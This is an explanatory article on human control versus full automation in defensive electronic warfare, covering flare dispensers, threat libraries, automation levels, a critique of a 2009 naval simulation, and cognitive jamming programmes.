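# Human operators and full automation in defensive electronic warfare

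## What does a defensive electronic warfare system do, and where does a person come in?

Defensive electronic warfare protects a platform, usually an aircraft or a ship, by detecting, jamming or deceiving the sensors and missiles that threaten it. A countermeasure is any response meant to defeat an incoming weapon or its sensor, such as a radio signal that jams a radar, a cloud of metal-coated fibres, or a flare that burns hotter than an engine. For decades a crew member operated this equipment by hand. Computers now do much of the work, and some aircraft can release a flare before anyone aboard has noticed the missile.

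*Survival Skills* (Scott, 2023), a trade-journal survey of helicopter protection in Europe, describes how software took over part of the crew's work. Early equipment came as separate boxes, and the crew had to interpret each warning and then fly a rehearsed manoeuvre, start a countermeasure, or both. According to Scott, as threats grew more complex and left very little time to respond, it became clear that this job would overwhelm aircrew. Designers therefore linked the warning sensors and countermeasures in a defensive aids suite, with a software controller that ranks the threats and computes a response. Scott assumes that crews are slow but gives no measurements of their speed.

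### One missile warning, step by step

Suppose a soldier fires a shoulder-launched, heat-seeking missile at a low-flying transport helicopter. The helicopter's missile warner has to detect the launch, usually from the ultraviolet or infrared light of the rocket motor. One widely used ultraviolet warner, MILDS, made by the German company Hensoldt, has four to six sensor heads spread around the airframe and can track up to eight objects at once. Much of its task is to distinguish a moving point of light from a stationary one, such as a fire on the ground. Hensoldt claims that it does this over cities with minimal false alarms. Newer warners use infrared sensors, which have a longer range and so give more warning time. For other kinds of missile, the helicopter needs a radar warning receiver to detect hostile radars and a laser warner to detect weapons that follow a laser beam or use one for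 aiming.

Identification comes next. For radars, the system compares what it senses with a threat library, which stores descriptions of known radars and missiles. A radar's entry includes details such as its frequency and the rhythm of its pulses. If the system finds a match, it can determine which weapon the radar probably belongs to and which response to use. One example is the AN/ALQ-136, an automatic jammer for attack helicopters. According to a US Army equipment guide that the Federation of American Scientists (FAS) keeps online, its makers programmed it for the pulse radars of the most critical weapons that the crew could expect to meet. The system can't match a radar that nobody expected, because the library has no entry for it. A heat-seeking missile sends out no radar signal of its own, so there is less to identify, and the warner mainly establishes that something is approaching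 and from where.

The system must then choose a response. The US Army's CH-47 Chinook, a heavy transport helicopter, carries its flares in a dispenser called the AN/ALE-47. The dispenser's central computer, the programmer, receives data from the missile detector, works out what to release and sends the firing commands. The helicopter's operating manual, *TM 1-1520-240-10*, describes two pieces of software in the programmer. One runs the calculations and communications. The other, the Mission Data File, can be edited by users to set which cartridges the dispenser carries, the order in which it releases them and how many it releases at a time.

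To release a cartridge, two units called sequencers pick a dispenser loaded with the right type and send it an electrical firing pulse. Inserting a safety pin cuts the firing power so that a flare can't injure anyone on the ground.

The last step is to judge whether the response worked, and the automatic part of the system provides little information about this. The sequencers count the remaining cartridges and register misfires. An older flare dispenser described in *TM 1-1520-240-10* also checks that the flare is burning. If a flare fails to ignite, the dispenser fires a second within 75 milliseconds, then a third, and after three failures it stops until someone presses a switch. None of these checks shows whether the missile has missed. Under the manual, the crew judges that by eye when the missile detector is out of action. The crew member who sees a launch fires the flares, tells the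 others over the intercom and, if more launches follow, keeps firing until the helicopter is clear. The evidence is even weaker against radar, since a tracking radar may go silent because the jamming worked or because its own crew switched it off.

### Countermeasures in the air and at sea

Chaff, the oldest of the common countermeasures, is a cloud of thin reflecting fibres that gives a radar a false echo. Flares give heat-seeking missiles a false heat source. Modern seekers are better at distinguishing a flare from an engine, so manufacturers now sell decoy flares in several parts. A jammer transmits its own signal, which either hides the radar's echo in noise or gives the radar a false one. Some decoys carry a small jammer away from the aircraft, either in a cartridge that the dispenser ejects or on a cable behind the aircraft. The cable version, called a towed decoy, is meant to look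 like a better target than the aircraft.

A directed infrared countermeasure does the same job as a flare, but it confuses the missile's guidance by pointing a laser at its seeker. DOT&E's *DAIRCM*, an entry in the 2019 annual report of the Pentagon's operational test office, describes one such system on two US helicopter types. Sensors around the aircraft send video to a processor, which looks for missiles, lasers and gunfire. If the processor finds a threat, it notifies the crew, and if the threat is a missile, it also starts the laser without waiting for anyone's approval. The office judged from preliminary results that the system could defeat several kinds of infrared-guided missile, though the Navy had not yet finished validating the computer model of its missile warning. A laser also doesn't run out as flares do, which removes one reason for having a person ration its use.

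Warships have systems with the same functions, but more people are involved. In *Operator Task Analysis of a Shipboard Electronic Warfare System*, Dyess (1992) studied the US Navy's AN/SLQ-32, which receives radio energy from every direction around the ship and reports each source's identity and bearing. It works alongside a chaff launcher called Super RBOC. The operator sits at a console in the combat information centre, the room from which officers fight the ship. An electronic warfare supervisor often sits at the next console, and a tactical action officer is in overall command. Unlike a helicopter pilot, who has to keep flying while responding to a missile warning, the AN/SLQ-32 operator has no other task. Even so, several incidents had shown a need to improve the system, which led Dyess to examine how long an operator needs to detect a radar signal, analyse it and act.

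Everything described so far is soft kill, which defeats a missile by confusing or diverting it. Hard kill destroys the missile, for example when a ship fires its own missiles or guns at it. The choice between them depends partly on the threat. An unguided rocket-propelled grenade has no seeker to deceive, so flares and jamming don't affect it. Scott describes a dispenser that the Swedish company Saab was developing in 2023 and expected to aim accurately enough to shoot such rockets down.

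Soft kill can still cause harm, so harmlessness is not a reason to give a machine a free hand with it. Dyess's glossary defines soft kill as making a weapon harmless only "to an intended target". A missile that loses its target still has its warhead and fuel, and it may find another target, as probably happened when the British container ship *Atlantic Conveyor* was hit in 1982. Flares also start fires, and a jammer can blind friendly radars along with hostile ones. An automatic system with data only on its own platform will record a diverted missile as a success wherever it lands.

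### Three modes and one switch

The AN/ALE-47 is a good example of how control passes between crew and computer, partly because it is so common. On its product page, *ALE-47 Airborne Countermeasures Dispenser System*, BAE Systems reports more than 4,000 of them on 37 types of platform in 30 countries. The company also says there that the automatic response "maximizes protection", but gives no data to support the claim.

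*AN/ALE-47 CMDS*, a 2012 brochure from Symetrics Industries, then the dispenser's prime contractor, describes what the aircrew and the dispenser's computer do in each mode. In manual operation, the aircrew decide that they need a countermeasure, pick a preprogrammed response and release it. In semi-automatic operation, the computer analyses the threat and selects the type, number, pattern and timing of the cartridges, then waits for the aircrew to consent. By the brochure's account, fully automatic operation differs only in that the computer does not wait for consent.

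The Chinook manual, *TM 1-1520-240-10*, describes the same dispenser differently. Its table of switch positions describes SEMI and AUTO in identical words. Both allow manual release, and both also trigger automatic release, "without operator action", once the missile detector finds a threat. A note in the flight procedures explains that "current programming" enables automatic release in SEMI as long as the missile warning sensor switch is on. A pilot who had read only the brochure would expect a request for consent in SEMI, but the dispenser would release flares without one.

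Both documents may be right, because the dispenser is programmable and users have set it up differently. The name of a mode is therefore poor evidence of whether a person approves releases on a given aircraft. That depends on how the aircraft's software handles the mode and which sensors the crew have connected to it.

Even in manual mode, a Chinook crew member chooses among stored programs that someone wrote long before the flight. Only the bypass mode, in which the pilot's switch fires the cartridges directly, ignores the stored values.

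### In, on and out of the loop

Writers on military automation usually sort these arrangements by where a person stands in relation to a "loop" of sensing, deciding and acting. With a human in the loop, the system acts only after a person approves. With a human on the loop, it acts by itself unless a supervising person stops it. With the human out of the loop, which is full automation, the system detects, decides and acts, and no one can approve or veto the individual response.

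US policy uses the same terms slightly differently because it concerns weapons that attack targets. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2023) counts a "fire and forget" missile as human in the loop because a person selected the target, even though nobody controls the missile afterwards. The 2024 *Defense Primer* counts a system as on the loop if operators can monitor it and halt an engagement. A flare dispenser meets this test easily, since the pilot can halt it by switching it to standby. But the first flares have gone by then, so the pilot supervises the series without controlling its start. Human Rights Watch raised this concern more generally in 2012 and classed weapons with very limited supervision as fully autonomous, however they are formally classified.

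Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, present a more detailed, ten-level scale that builds on earlier work by Sheridan and William Verplank. The table lists the levels in paraphrase, each with an example from countermeasures.

| Level | What the computer does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gives no help; the person decides and acts | A crew member sees a launch and fires flares by hand |
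| 2 | Offers the full set of options | A Chinook crew choose among the stored release programs |
| 3 | Narrows the options to a few | Imagined: a display hides programs unsuited to the threat |
| 4 | Suggests one option | Imagined: a display recommends a turn, and the pilot flies it |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if the person approves | Semi-automatic mode as Symetrics Industries describe it |
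| 6 | Allows a limited time for a veto, then acts | Imagined: a ship's decoy launcher counts down and fires unless the operator cancels |
| 7 | Acts, and always informs the person | The laser system that DOT&E describe, which alerts the crew as it starts jamming |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the person on request | Imagined: a jammer keeps a log that the crew can call up |
| 9 | Acts, and informs the person only if its program calls for it | Imagined: a suite reports only its most serious threats |
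| 10 | Decides and acts alone, ignoring the person | Imagined: a dispenser with no off switch and no override |

Level 5 corresponds to a human in the loop, and level 6 to a human on the loop in the strict sense, where the operator has a real chance to veto each response. From level 7 up, the individual response is fully automated.

A single level of automation seldom describes a whole system, however, and Parasuraman and colleagues did not intend it to. They divided the work into four functions (acquiring information, analysing it, selecting an action and carrying it out) and allowed each its own level. A dispenser that waits for consent is highly automated in the first two functions, has a computer propose the action in the third, and needs the operator only for the fourth. Whether to automate defensive electronic warfare is therefore too broad a question, because the answer can differ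 between functions. Few people, for example, would ask an operator to watch for ultraviolet flashes by eye when a sensor can do it.

### Four jobs for a person

The loop and the scale both focus on the seconds around a release. People also shape the outcome hours or months beforehand, and it helps to distinguish four jobs.

When responses require approval, the computer chooses one and a person decides whether to release it. That person can notice things the sensors do not register, but must understand the situation and act before the missile arrives. If the person is slow or distracted, the aircraft goes undefended.

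A person who can veto a countermeasure has no more time to decide than one who must approve it, but if the person with the veto does nothing, the system releases the countermeasure. The aircraft stays protected, though a distracted operator may fail to prevent a wasted flare, jamming at the wrong moment or a missile being diverted towards someone else. Which arrangement is safer depends on which mistake matters more, and that will differ between a lone helicopter and a ship in a crowded formation.

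Other people write the rules beforehand. MASS (2024), a British electronic warfare company, describes a cycle in which specialists find and analyse data on threats, develop countermeasures, program each piece of equipment, test and trial it, and begin again. The company says hundreds of people contribute in some way before a ship meets a missile. They have time to test an idea repeatedly, which an operator does not, but they don't know what the conditions will be on the day of an attack. MASS, which sells services in this field, expects artificial intelligence to push this work further into the background and reduce the number of people it requires.

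Somebody must also decide when to switch the system on and in which mode. On the Chinook, the crew set the mode and the warning-sensor switch, and the manual advises OFF or STANDBY for take-off and landing. This decision can require substantial judgement. US policy on autonomous weapons requires human judgement over the use of force, and a person can exercise it by assessing the surroundings and deciding to deploy a weapon that then operates alone (Congressional Research Service, 2026).

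The decision to switch on also depends on trust. A US programme description from the late 1990s, also in the FAS collection, records 141 cases over ten years of things falling off aircraft that involved the Navy's previous dispenser. That dispenser's unreliability had become "entrenched in the operator's mindset", and the programme office expected that it would be hard to persuade crews to rely on the AN/ALE-47. A crew with that history might well leave an automatic mode unused. The division of work can also change during a flight. Under another US Army aircraft manual, *TM 55-1510-220-10*, an operator may override the programmed mode, and the pilot who sees a launch fires and takes command of the dispenser.

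The dispute is mostly about the first two jobs, approval and veto. The trade magazine Intersec (2022) argues for machine decisions because people cannot decide fast enough or weigh so many signals and possible responses. When time is short, waiting for approval is a problem even if the right response is obvious. Complexity is a reason to let a computer choose the response, but a person could still approve it whenever the missile is far enough away. The argument against full automation is that manoeuvre, the use of assets for the mission and cooperation between platforms may need a thinking operator, and that automation may represent deception and surprise poorly.

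## How much time does a person have to decide?

The time available to defend against a missile is the distance at which its target detects it, divided by its speed. Every step of the defence has to fit into that time, including any decision by a person. One argument for full automation is that there is no longer enough time for a person to decide. The argument dates back to at least 1988, when D. G. Kiely predicted in a book on naval electronic warfare that crews in a major operation would not have time to assess what their sensors showed and then commit weapons to individual threats, so software would do both. Andrews, Artelt and colleagues (2009) quote that prediction in *Integrated Electronic Warfare Systems aboard the United States Navy 21st Century Warship* and try to quantify it by simulating a ship under missile attack with and without a person in the defensive chain. They were six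 master's students at the Naval Postgraduate School, all from US Navy warfare centres.

### From detection to impact

Andrews and colleagues assume that a ship detects an anti-ship missile 10 miles (8.7 nautical miles) away. At Mach 0.8, or about 609 miles an hour, the missile arrives 59 seconds later. At Mach 1.5 the ship has 32 seconds, and at Mach 3 it has 16. They rate the slowest case as the most likely and the fastest as the worst. According to War on the Rocks' *Red Sky in Morning*, Russia announced in 2017 that an even faster cruise missile, the Mach 8 Zircon, had reached initial operational capability. By the same arithmetic, it would cover 10 miles in about 6 seconds.

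Detection distance matters as much as speed. Many anti-ship missiles skim the water, where a ship's radar is unlikely to pick them up at long range, and the most dangerous ones switch on their own radar seekers only for the last part of the flight. The team therefore considered the case in which the seeker's signal is the ship's first warning from any source, including other ships and aircraft. They had in mind a Russian missile that NATO calls Sizzler. According to a 2007 press report they quote, it releases a warhead within 10 nautical miles of the target, and the warhead then accelerates to Mach 3. They describe the time this leaves as less than a minute, but at a steady Mach 3 the warhead would cover 10 nautical miles in 18 seconds.

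Earlier detection gives people considerably more time to decide. *Red Sky in Morning* considers detection at 20 nautical miles, a distance that the missiles that hit the frigate USS Stark in 1987 took almost two minutes to cover. The article estimates that a modern missile that accelerates to Mach 3 would cover it in only 45 seconds. It argues that weapons faster than Mach 5 make it nearly impossible for people even to take in the information.

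Recent fighting in the Red Sea gives some idea of how far away ships detect missiles in practice. In January 2024 a Houthi cruise missile came within about a mile of the destroyer USS Gravely before the ship's automated Phalanx gun shot it down, as Lendon reported in *A Houthi missile was just seconds from hitting a US warship*. A missile flying at Mach 0.8 covers a mile in 6 seconds. But The War Zone's *Phalanx CIWS Downs Houthi Missile Dangerously Close To Destroyer* adds, quoting the same CNN report, that US destroyers had intercepted earlier missiles at eight miles or more. Because the interceptors needed time to reach them, the ships must have detected those missiles farther out, probably beyond 10 miles.

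The Houthis also fired ballistic missiles, which fly at about 3,000 miles an hour, according to Vice Admiral Brad Cooper in Rev's *Inside Look at U.S. Navy Response to Houthi Red Sea Attacks*. The same programme gave their range as up to about 300 miles, so the longest shots would spend roughly six minutes in the air. The time a ship can use depends on when somebody notices the launch. CBS News reports that destroyer crews often had only seconds to decide whether to engage and with which weapon, and Task & Purpose writes of "literal seconds" aboard the USS Carney. These are journalists' descriptions and apparently not timed measurements. Still, CBS News describes people making these decisions on four warships that had shot down more than a dozen ballistic missiles, so a window of seconds does not rule out a human decision.

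A helicopter crew may have far less time. Aviation Today's *Beating Ballistic Threats* (2008) estimates that a shoulder-fired guided missile takes around 3 seconds to hit a helicopter more than a kilometre away. Such missiles can have a range of more than 5 kilometres, and the longest shots must take longer. The 3 seconds have to cover the warning, the choice of flares and the time the flares need to draw the missile away. An unguided rocket-propelled grenade fired from a rooftop 40 yards away hits in about 250 milliseconds. One company had proposed a launcher that would fire a barrier into the grenade's path 50 milliseconds after the sensor's signal, which is too soon for a person to approve the launch.

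Warning of a radar-guided missile can also come late. Paul Kennard, a former Royal Air Force helicopter pilot and electronic warfare instructor, explains in European Security & Defence's *Countermeasures against SAMs and AAMs* (2025) that an enemy can steer some of these missiles by datalink for most of the flight, and that their own radars turn on only near the end.

Manufacturers have designed systems for these reaction times. According to Scott, the control unit in the Airborne Missile Protection System, which Hensoldt sells with the Israeli company Bird Aerosystems, starts releasing countermeasures while it alerts the crew. There seems to be little alternative for a helicopter under fire from a kilometre away. The case for automation is weaker on a ship, where the crew has from several seconds to a minute or more.

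### The 2009 simulation

Andrews and colleagues first planned a system with no human in it, because they thought a person would make it too slow. After "much discussion" about telling friend from foe, they concluded that they could not remove the person altogether. The laws of war and the difficulty of holding anyone accountable for an autonomous weapon also led them to this conclusion. Their requirements, based partly on talks with staff of a carrier strike group, were that the system be quick enough to counter hypersonic missiles detected at close range but also let a person intervene whenever the commander chose.

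The team then asked how much a person could do before the ship ran out of time. In their main model, requests to engage missiles arrive two, four or seven at a time, for a light, moderate or heavy attack. Each request waits for one of two electronic warfare transmitters, which charges, engages the missile and resets. Engaging a missile takes about a second and always works. If eight requests are already in the system, the next one goes to the ship's other defences.

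To represent a human operator, the team added a random delay before the queue. They estimated its length from how much the person had to do, using the ten-level scale of Parasuraman and colleagues. Their estimates were 4 seconds for a chance to veto, 6 seconds to approve a suggestion, and up to 30 seconds to do everything by hand.

The team ran 21 combinations of attack and delay, each with 1,000 repetitions of ten simulated hours. They wanted a response within 12 seconds of detection and set a limit of 14 seconds, which leaves about 2 seconds before a Mach 3 missile hits. The table shows the average response times in seconds. Its third column gives the true average of each delay, calculated from the shortest, most likely and longest values the team chose.

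| What the person does | Delay as labelled | True average delay | Light attack | Heavy attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 0 | 4.45 | 10.31 |
| May veto | 4 | 5.3 | 9.71 | 11.07 |
| Approves a suggestion | 6 | 6.7 | 11.03 | 15.05 |
| Acts on a single suggestion | 8 | 8.0 | 12.36 | 13.37 |
| Picks from a short list | 10 | 9.3 | 13.68 | 16.97 |
| Picks from all the options | 15 | 12.7 | 17.00 | 17.63 |
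| Does everything | 30 | 22.7 | 26.98 | 28.32 |

On these figures, a person has time to decide in a light attack. The average response takes 4.45 seconds with no human, 9.71 with the "4-second" delay and 12.36 with an 8-second delay, all within the limit. In a heavy attack, the response stays within the limit with the "4-second" delay, at 11.07 seconds, but not with the "6-second" delay. The team advised keeping the human delay to 8 seconds or less in light and moderate attacks, which by their estimates means offering the operator one suggestion. In heavy attacks, they advised giving the operator only a veto, with about 4 seconds to use it. They ended by preferring systems that "reduce or eliminate" the need for human decision makers, although they had already decided that they could not do without one.

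### Problems with the numbers

Andrews and colleagues did not time any operators, and call their human delays "assumed and estimated but realistic". They also labelled the most likely value of each delay as its mean. The "4-second" delay ranges from 2 to 10 seconds with a peak at 4, and a triangular distribution of that shape averages (2 + 4 + 10) / 3, or 5.3 seconds. The "30-second" delay averages 22.7 seconds, which is less than its label.

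With the true averages, addition reproduces the light-attack results. For example, 5.3 seconds plus the 4.45 that the system needs on its own is about 9.8, and the simulated result was 9.71. Every row of the light-attack column matches to within 0.15 seconds. These results are therefore the team's own guess about people plus a constant, so a reader who doubts the guess has no independent reason to believe them.

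Estimating the delay for a veto is odd, because an engineer can choose it. A ship's system could count down from 3 seconds every time. The countdown could also run while a request waits for a free transmitter, whereas in the model the request joins the queue only after the person has finished deciding.

The heavy-attack results are stranger, because the average response time falls from 15.05 seconds to 13.37 as the labelled delay rises from 6 to 8, and a longer delay should never shorten the response by much. The team call the 6-second run an outlier and blame abnormally long charging and resetting times, but the problem seems to affect more than one run. The heavy-attack average exceeds the light-attack average by 5.9 seconds with no human, 4.0 with the 6-second delay and 3.3 with the 10-second delay, but by no more than 1.4 seconds in any other row. Those three heavy-attack runs also had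 the largest shares of requests turned away because the queue was full.

A random delay can shorten a queue by spreading out requests that arrived together, which may explain why the extra wait drops when a person first enters the model. This effect cannot explain why the extra wait then appears and disappears as the delay grows, so something besides the human probably differed between the runs.

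The light and moderate results raise a similar doubt. They are identical to a hundredth of a second at every delay, including the slowest response, although the moderate attack was supposed to bring twice as many requests. The most likely explanation is that both sets came from the same input.

These faults affect the advice because approving a suggestion corresponds to the 6-second delay, and the 6-second run is the outlier. If its heavy-attack average had fallen midway between those of the neighbouring runs, it would have been about 12.2 seconds, within the 14-second limit. The case for allowing only a veto would then have depended on the stricter 12-second goal.

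That limit is also a worst-case figure. The team says that most anti-ship missiles are subsonic, and against a Mach 0.8 missile the ship has 59 seconds. Even a person doing everything took an average of 28.32 seconds in the heavy attack, less than half that time. Averages hide slow responses, but automation produces those too. In the light attack with no human, the slowest response took 87.83 seconds.

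The model makes the operator's task too easy in one respect. If seven requests arrived together and one person dealt with them in turn, taking 22.7 seconds over each, the last would wait more than two and a half minutes. The simulated average was 28.32 seconds, so the operator in the model must be considering all seven at once. A real heavy attack could be much harder on a single person than these results suggest.

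The team built a second model that added the ship's hard-kill weapons. They report that longer human delays led to more misses, but the model could not have shown this. The delay applies only to hard kill, and after the delay, a random draw against a fixed probability determines whether the shot hits. The success rate was 70% both with no human and with an average delay of almost 35 seconds. Average misses rose from 15.10 to 15.17 between those two cases but fell to 15.07 with the "4-second" delay, and differences that small look like chance.

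They also judge this second model's average response times, 46 to 60 seconds, far too slow for the 14-second limit. But that limit applies to a Mach 3 missile. The missiles in the second model fly at around 450 knots, and the ones assigned to hard kill start more than 10 nautical miles away, at least 72 seconds from impact.

The most serious problem, which would remain even if every number were right, is that the simulation could not have found a benefit from human judgement. The team kept a person in the system to tell friend from foe, but assumed that every target entering the model was a correctly classified hostile missile. With no airliners or friendly aircraft in the model, the operator has no mistake to catch and can only add delay. The result is therefore not evidence that human judgement has no benefit. *Multi-Agent Simulation*, another Naval Postgraduate School paper, says that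 missiles have become so fast that watchstanders may be unable to communicate and react in time, but that air defence still "does require human judgment" because the circumstances vary so widely.

### When is it worth asking the operator?

Weighing a person's judgement against the time it takes requires estimating the harm from mistakes and from delay. The rule below is this reference's own illustration, and its numbers are only examples.

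Suppose that a warning system raises an alarm, and the defence can either respond at once or consult an operator first. If the alarm is false, consulting saves the cost of a needless response whenever the operator stops it. If the missile is real, the operator may wrongly veto the response or may let it through late. Consulting is worthwhile if

q·v·C > (1 − q)·L·[w·b + (1 − w)·d]

| Symbol | Meaning | Example value |
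|---|---|---|
| q | Chance that the alarm is false | 0.5 |
| v | Share of false responses that the operator stops | 0.8 |
| C | Cost of a false response | 1 or 1,000 |
| L | Loss if the missile hits | 1,000 |
| w | Chance that the operator wrongly vetoes a needed response | 0.1 |
| b | Cut in the probability of a hit that a prompt response buys | 0.9 |
| d | Part of b lost through delay | 0.05 |

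The left side is the expected saving on false alarms, and the right side is the expected loss on real missiles. A wrong veto loses all of b, while a late release loses only d. With the example values, the bracket is 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.05 = 0.135, and multiplying by 0.5 and by 1,000 makes the right side 67.5.

If C is 1 for a flare, the left side is 0.4, far below 67.5, so the system should release the flare without asking the operator. If C is 1,000 for firing a weapon near friendly aircraft, which makes a false response as bad as being hit, the left side is 400 and the system should consult the operator. With the same alarm and operator, the system should start consulting the operator when C reaches about 169, roughly a sixth of the loss from a hit.

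Arguably, 1 is too low a value of C for a flare. According to European Security & Defence, no missile warner detects every missile, and its makers have to trade detection against false alarms. Frequent false alarms can use up the flares and lead crews to ignore warnings. A needless flare can also give away a low-flying aircraft's position, especially at night. These effects raise C well above the price of a cartridge, but it would still have to reach about 169 before consulting the crew made sense, even with plenty of time to ask them.

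Arrival times affect the rule through d. A ship that detects a Mach 0.8 missile at 10 miles has 59 seconds, so a few seconds of human delay should do it little harm. For a helicopter crew with 3 seconds, the simulation's average veto delay of 5.3 seconds would outlast the missile's flight. If delay forfeits everything, d equals 0.9 and the right side of the rule rises to 450, so automation beats consulting even when C is 1,000. Near friendly aircraft, however, consulting remains the better choice until d reaches about 0.79, so delay must do most of its possible harm before automation is better.

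The rule favours automation in that last case, but it compares only responding automatically with consulting. A third option is to leave the weapon switched off. With C at 1,000 and d at 0.9, the average loss is 500 from false responses if the weapon responds automatically, 550 if it consults, and 450 from missiles it would have stopped if it is switched off. Switching it off is therefore the best of the three. Even if there is no time to ask during an attack, somebody can decide beforehand that a weapon should not fire automatically where friendly aircraft are present.

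The share of false alarms, q, also matters. Near friendly aircraft, with d again at 0.05, consulting is worthwhile only if more than about one alarm in seven is false. A ship that knows it is under attack might therefore have good reason to switch to automatic responses. But the same attack may bring many friendly aircraft and confused reports, so q could rise when the crew expect it to fall.

The values of v and w are the least certain because they depend on how well people use a veto, and both probably get worse as time runs short. Where the system needs approval, w must also include every response lost because the operator never answered.

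The rule is also limited, like the 2009 simulation, in that it lets the operator stop a response but not improve one. An operator who turned the ship to help a decoy work, for example, might lower the chance of a hit below what the automatic response achieves alone. One would subtract that gain from the bracket. If the gain were large enough to make the bracket negative, consulting the operator would be worthwhile even if every alarm were real.

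## Can automation cope with threats it was not built for?

In the rule above, a prompt response cuts the probability of a hit by b, which the example set at 0.9. That value may be reasonable for a missile the system's designers had studied. But the system may respond just as quickly to a missile they did not anticipate, using an unsuitable countermeasure, and b could then be close to zero. Cook, Cranmer, Adams and Angus argued in a 2002 paper for NATO that automated electronic warfare will keep encountering such threats and may need a thinking operator to handle them. Their paper is conceptual and reports no experiment, so its premises need checking against other evidence.

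### The argument from unforeseen threats

Cook and colleagues first argue that engineers can verify a system only against a finite set of conditions, and that combat may produce others. DOT&E's *Test and Evaluation Resources* supports this, reporting that recent US electronic warfare programmes for ships had only two threat models validated by the intelligence community available for operational testing. Rival powers are also developing weapons faster than the Pentagon can build validated models of them. But the shortage also affects human operators, because crews can't rehearse against a missile that nobody has modelled. DOT&E wants the same improved simulators for training them.

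Enemies also change their tactics between and during wars. *Improving the Capabilities of Cognitive Radar & EW Systems*, by the German electronics company Rohde & Schwarz, describes the wartime reserve mode, which a radar's owners hold back until a war starts so that enemy libraries have no entry for it. The company has a commercial interest in the problem, but its reasoning is sound. Changing a radar also gets cheaper once its signal depends on software.

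Another premise is that fixed rules fail on ambiguous signals. Suppose a signal fits both a missile's seeker and a fishing boat's radar. On an ordinary day, boats vastly outnumber missiles, so the signal almost certainly comes from a boat. During an attack, that may no longer be true. A rule that always assumes a missile will waste decoys on fishing boats, while one that always assumes a boat will eventually leave the ship undefended against a real missile. Designers can reduce the problem by letting the crew change the rule when the danger rises, though many would still call that a fixed rule. Ambiguity is therefore more of a problem for simple rules than for automation in general.

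Cook and colleagues also object that designs favour confirming an identity over indicating doubt. A crew shown only a radar's name has less reason to look again than one shown a 60% match, even though the name seems more useful. A designer could add a measure of confidence without changing who approves the response, but it is difficult to make that measure accurate for signals unlike any in the library.

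Finally, the operator has to deal with whatever the automation can't handle, and may have spent hours just watching it work. Cook and colleagues expect an operator in this position to be less aware of the situation than one who had been doing the work all along.

That premise is a problem for their conclusion, because if automation leaves operators less aware, they may do badly in the very cases that justify having them. The other premises suggest that an automatic defence will sometimes be wrong, perhaps with no outward sign, but they don't show that a person would be right. To show that, Cook and colleagues would need evidence that people recognise unfamiliar threats better than machines do, and can do so in the time available. Without this evidence, the argument supports either keeping operators busy with ordinary cases so that they are ready for unfamiliar ones, or building a machine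 that can handle unfamiliar threats by itself.

Cook and colleagues set four requirements for automation: universality, transparency, criticality and pace. These terms are broad, but they could be applied to a defensive aids suite in the following way. Universality would require the suite to work in all the conditions it might meet, including those its designers never tested. Transparency would require the crew to be able to see what the suite is doing and the level of confidence in its assessments. Criticality concerns the consequences of a mistake, so the suite should have a higher threshold for firing a weapon near friendly aircraft than for releasing a flare. Pace would require the suite to respond within the seconds of an engagement and to adapt over the weeks in which an enemy changes its methods.

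All of these are hard to satisfy together. A machine that adapts quickly to new threats would do well on universality and pace, but its crew would find it harder to predict.

### How a library lookup fails

Each entry in a threat library gives a range of values for features such as the interval between a radar's pulses, and the system looks for an entry whose ranges contain its measurements. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, says current airborne systems must identify a radar before they can choose a jamming technique. Even the F-22 and F-35, the most advanced American fighters, carry a preprogrammed library of signals and jamming profiles, according to The National Interest.

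If no entry matches, the system can still warn the crew about an unknown radar, and it may have a general-purpose response to fall back on. A false match is worse because the system identifies the new radar as a known one and applies the wrong countermeasure. Suppose an entry covers pulse intervals from 950 to 1,050 microseconds. A new radar with an interval of 1,040 would match it. Narrowing the range to between 990 and 1,010 would exclude the new radar, but it would also exclude a familiar one that had drifted to 1,015. If the two radars' values overlap, no range can prevent both errors.

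### How a learning system is supposed to work

Cognitive electronic warfare uses machine learning to recognise unfamiliar signals or to choose and adapt a response. It is the best reply to Cook and colleagues because it would not require anyone to have anticipated the particular threat.

People use the term "cognitive" in different ways. *Cognitive Electronic Warfare* (Haigh, 2026) reserves it for systems that learn from their own actions after deployment, quickly enough to help the mission and with minimal human supervision. Air & Space Forces Magazine uses it for applying artificial intelligence or machine learning to analyse signals and work out how best to jam or deceive their source. A system trained on the ground and then frozen would meet the magazine's definition but not Haigh's, so a product that its manufacturer calls cognitive may not learn after deployment.

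The system runs through a loop in Haigh's stronger sense. For example, a fighter might pick up a radar signal that matches nothing in its library.

An automated system has to detect that a signal is new. It can measure how much the signal differs from each entry in its library of known radars and treat it as unfamiliar if every difference exceeds a threshold. If the threshold is too low, the system will keep classifying faulty or badly tuned radars as new ones, but raising it too far will make the system miss modest changes to a familiar radar.

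The system then tries to infer what the radar is doing. A radar that sweeps past the fighter every ten seconds is probably searching, while one that stays on the fighter is probably tracking it and may be guiding a missile. The system can infer this without identifying the type of radar, but it must separate the signal from the hostile, friendly and neutral ones around it, which is hard in crowded airspace.

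The electronic warfare system must then choose a response by adjusting settings that Intersec calls "knobs". Ten knobs with five positions each would give nearly 10 million combinations, far too many to try in turn. The system would have to start with whatever worked against similar radars, then decide whether to repeat its best response so far or try another that might be better. Machine-learning researchers constantly face the same choice, but a bad guess that would waste a little time in a laboratory could lead to a missile hitting the fighter.

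After responding, the system checks for signs that the radar has changed its behaviour. If a tracking radar goes back to searching, the jamming may have worked. The system raises its estimate of how effective that response is, or lowers it if nothing happened, and repeats the process.

All of this depends on the threat transmitting a signal. A heat-seeking missile doesn't, so the loop offers little to a helicopter crew with 3 seconds before impact.

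### From ARC to the jammers in service

DARPA started a programme called Adaptive Radar Countermeasures (ARC) to build such a loop for aircraft. It asked industry for proposals in July 2012, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *DARPA issues solicitation for EW program to counter digitally programmable adaptive radar* (2012). It wanted software that would isolate an unknown radar, deduce the threat it posed, create a countermeasure, and judge the result from what the radar did next. It also wanted to add the software to existing equipment without extensive changes to the radio hardware. BAE Systems' *New Intelligent EW System to Counter Evolving Radar Threats* (2014) reports that DARPA had chosen the company for the programme's second phase, in which it would deliver a prototype.

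ARC had a sister programme called Behavioral Learning for Adaptive Electronic Warfare, or BLADE. Paul Tilghman, a DARPA programme manager, told AFCEA, an American association for military electronics, that such systems could characterise an enemy's equipment and devise a countermeasure in real time. DARPA's director at the time, Arati Prabhakar, told a congressional subcommittee much the same thing. Both were describing programmes their own agency sponsored. DARPA's summary of ARC lists goals but no results, so it is not evidence that such systems work in combat.

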